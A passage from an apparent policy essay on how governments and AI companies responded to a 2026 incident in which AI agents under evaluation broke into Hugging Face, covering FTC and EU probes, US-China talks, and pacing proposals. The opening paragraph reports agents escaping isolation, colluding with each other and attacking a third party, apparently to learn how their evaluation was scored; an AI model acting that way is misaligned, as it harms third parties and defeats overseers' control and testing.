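In July 2026 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI, which had been evaluating the agents' cybersecurity skills, called the break-in a "warning shot". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

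After the incident, a government waiting for evidence that developers could lose control of their systems had some. It was a real event outside the laboratory, so it is harder to dismiss than a forecast. But it wasn't a catastrophe, and one company's failed precautions don't establish how likely a catastrophe is.

Officials in the United States and Europe mostly responded with existing laws. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*,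 2026).

By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such tests outside the EU's AI law. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

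These officials are mainly trying to learn what two companies did and whether they broke the law. Their findings could later support a case for an international limit, but none of these steps commits a government to a limit or identifies a finding that would lead it to agree to one.

The closest thing to an international response came on 25 September, when the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the agreement followed weeks of calls from prominent people in technology and politics for stricter regulation. The break-in may well have contributed, though the two governments mentioned only incidents in general in their statements.

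Evidence that AI can break into computers can also encourage a race, because it makes AI look more useful to a state that fears its rival, as well as more dangerous. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

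In the entry model from the previous section, news can raise both the risk of catastrophe and the value of winning. If news raised the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 20%, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would join, unless the same news also raised the value of winning from 1.5 to 1.6. India's 1974 nuclear test had a similarly mixed effect until suppliers made staying outside the treaty less attractive. No supplier put comparable pressure on the United States after the Hugging Face incident, so any change in US policy would have had to come from the news alone, and there is little sign of one.

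### What the United States and China have agreed

In September, President Donald Trump called concerns about AI safety a "hoax", according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just repeated his call for an industry-wide slowdown, outside audits and international safeguards. Trump was dismissing the danger, not waiting to learn how large it is.

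Later that month Trump and President Xi Jinping met at the White House and agreed to the incident channel. They also set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of what Trump prefers to call "super intelligence", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is fairly direct evidence that rivalry was a motive, since he cited the American lead rather than a gap in the evidence.

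Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for pre-release testing of advanced models before their next meeting, in Shenzhen in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) says the aim was to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings while the two countries kept competing. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

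The United States and China seem to come closest to learning when they exchange test methods and warnings. These exchanges resemble the early visits between Argentine and Brazilian nuclear plants, which led to inspections only several years later. The AI dialogue is only a few months old, so it is too early to know whether it will produce results.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but he accepted that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on preventing security risks and to keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. The next day Trump said he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails".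 Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action.

The promise about military decisions would not limit how powerful a system either country could build. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said competition between the two countries would not affect the promise, and AsiaOne's report gives no sign that either side offered to relax chip rules in exchange for restraint. The chip controls therefore look more like an effort to stay ahead than a bargaining offer. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs on the agenda.

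China's position is harder to interpret. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the China analyst Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But the essay doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Chinese companies are also pursuing the kind of progress it describes, and Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to train itself fully.

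Xi had also asked for shared rules and technical standards in July, at a conference in Shanghai. China is behind the United States and has more to gain from joint rules, so his appeals could reflect real concern, a wish to narrow the American lead, or both. The essay shows that the danger is now a respectable subject in China, but not what evidence would persuade the government to accept a limit, or that China is holding out for a particular concession.

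### Proposals from AI companies and their staff

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter in which they asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools would let governments slow AI down later without committing them to do so now. This proposal fits the argument for keeping options open better than most of what governments have done, because it would help make a later choice possible instead of just postponing it.

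Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside laboratories, and wanted the government to be able to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

The waiting period would slow development and give evaluators time to study each model before it affected its successor. But if only American companies observed it, two 90-day waits would use up about six months of the seven-month lead that American models have over Chinese ones.

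According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks has a point, because testing and paperwork would burden small competitors more than Anthropic, which already has the staff to handle them. But Anthropic would also have to accept delays and a government veto over its training. His objection is about who would gain from the rules, so better evidence about the danger wouldn't settle it. This is a dispute over terms, like those Fearon described between states, and it could delay American support for a treaty even if everyone agreed about the risk.

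### Treaties that move more slowly

Ten parties, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, signed the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* on the day it opened for signature in September 2024. It comes into force once five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. The convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but sets no limit on how capable an AI system may be. It also largely exempts national security and research on systems not yet in use. A government could therefore sign without weakening its competitive position in AI, so we can infer little from its signature about whether it would accept a limit on frontier AI.

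Rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, would restrict military uses more directly. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing such rules but left open whether they would be legally binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia had also resisted binding rules.

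Governments may have come to understand the technology better during some of those 13 years, but the remaining dispute is about how far the rules should bind them, so the delay looks more like bargaining than waiting for information. The experts now have until late 2028, two years, to write a text. That is about a year after Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers.
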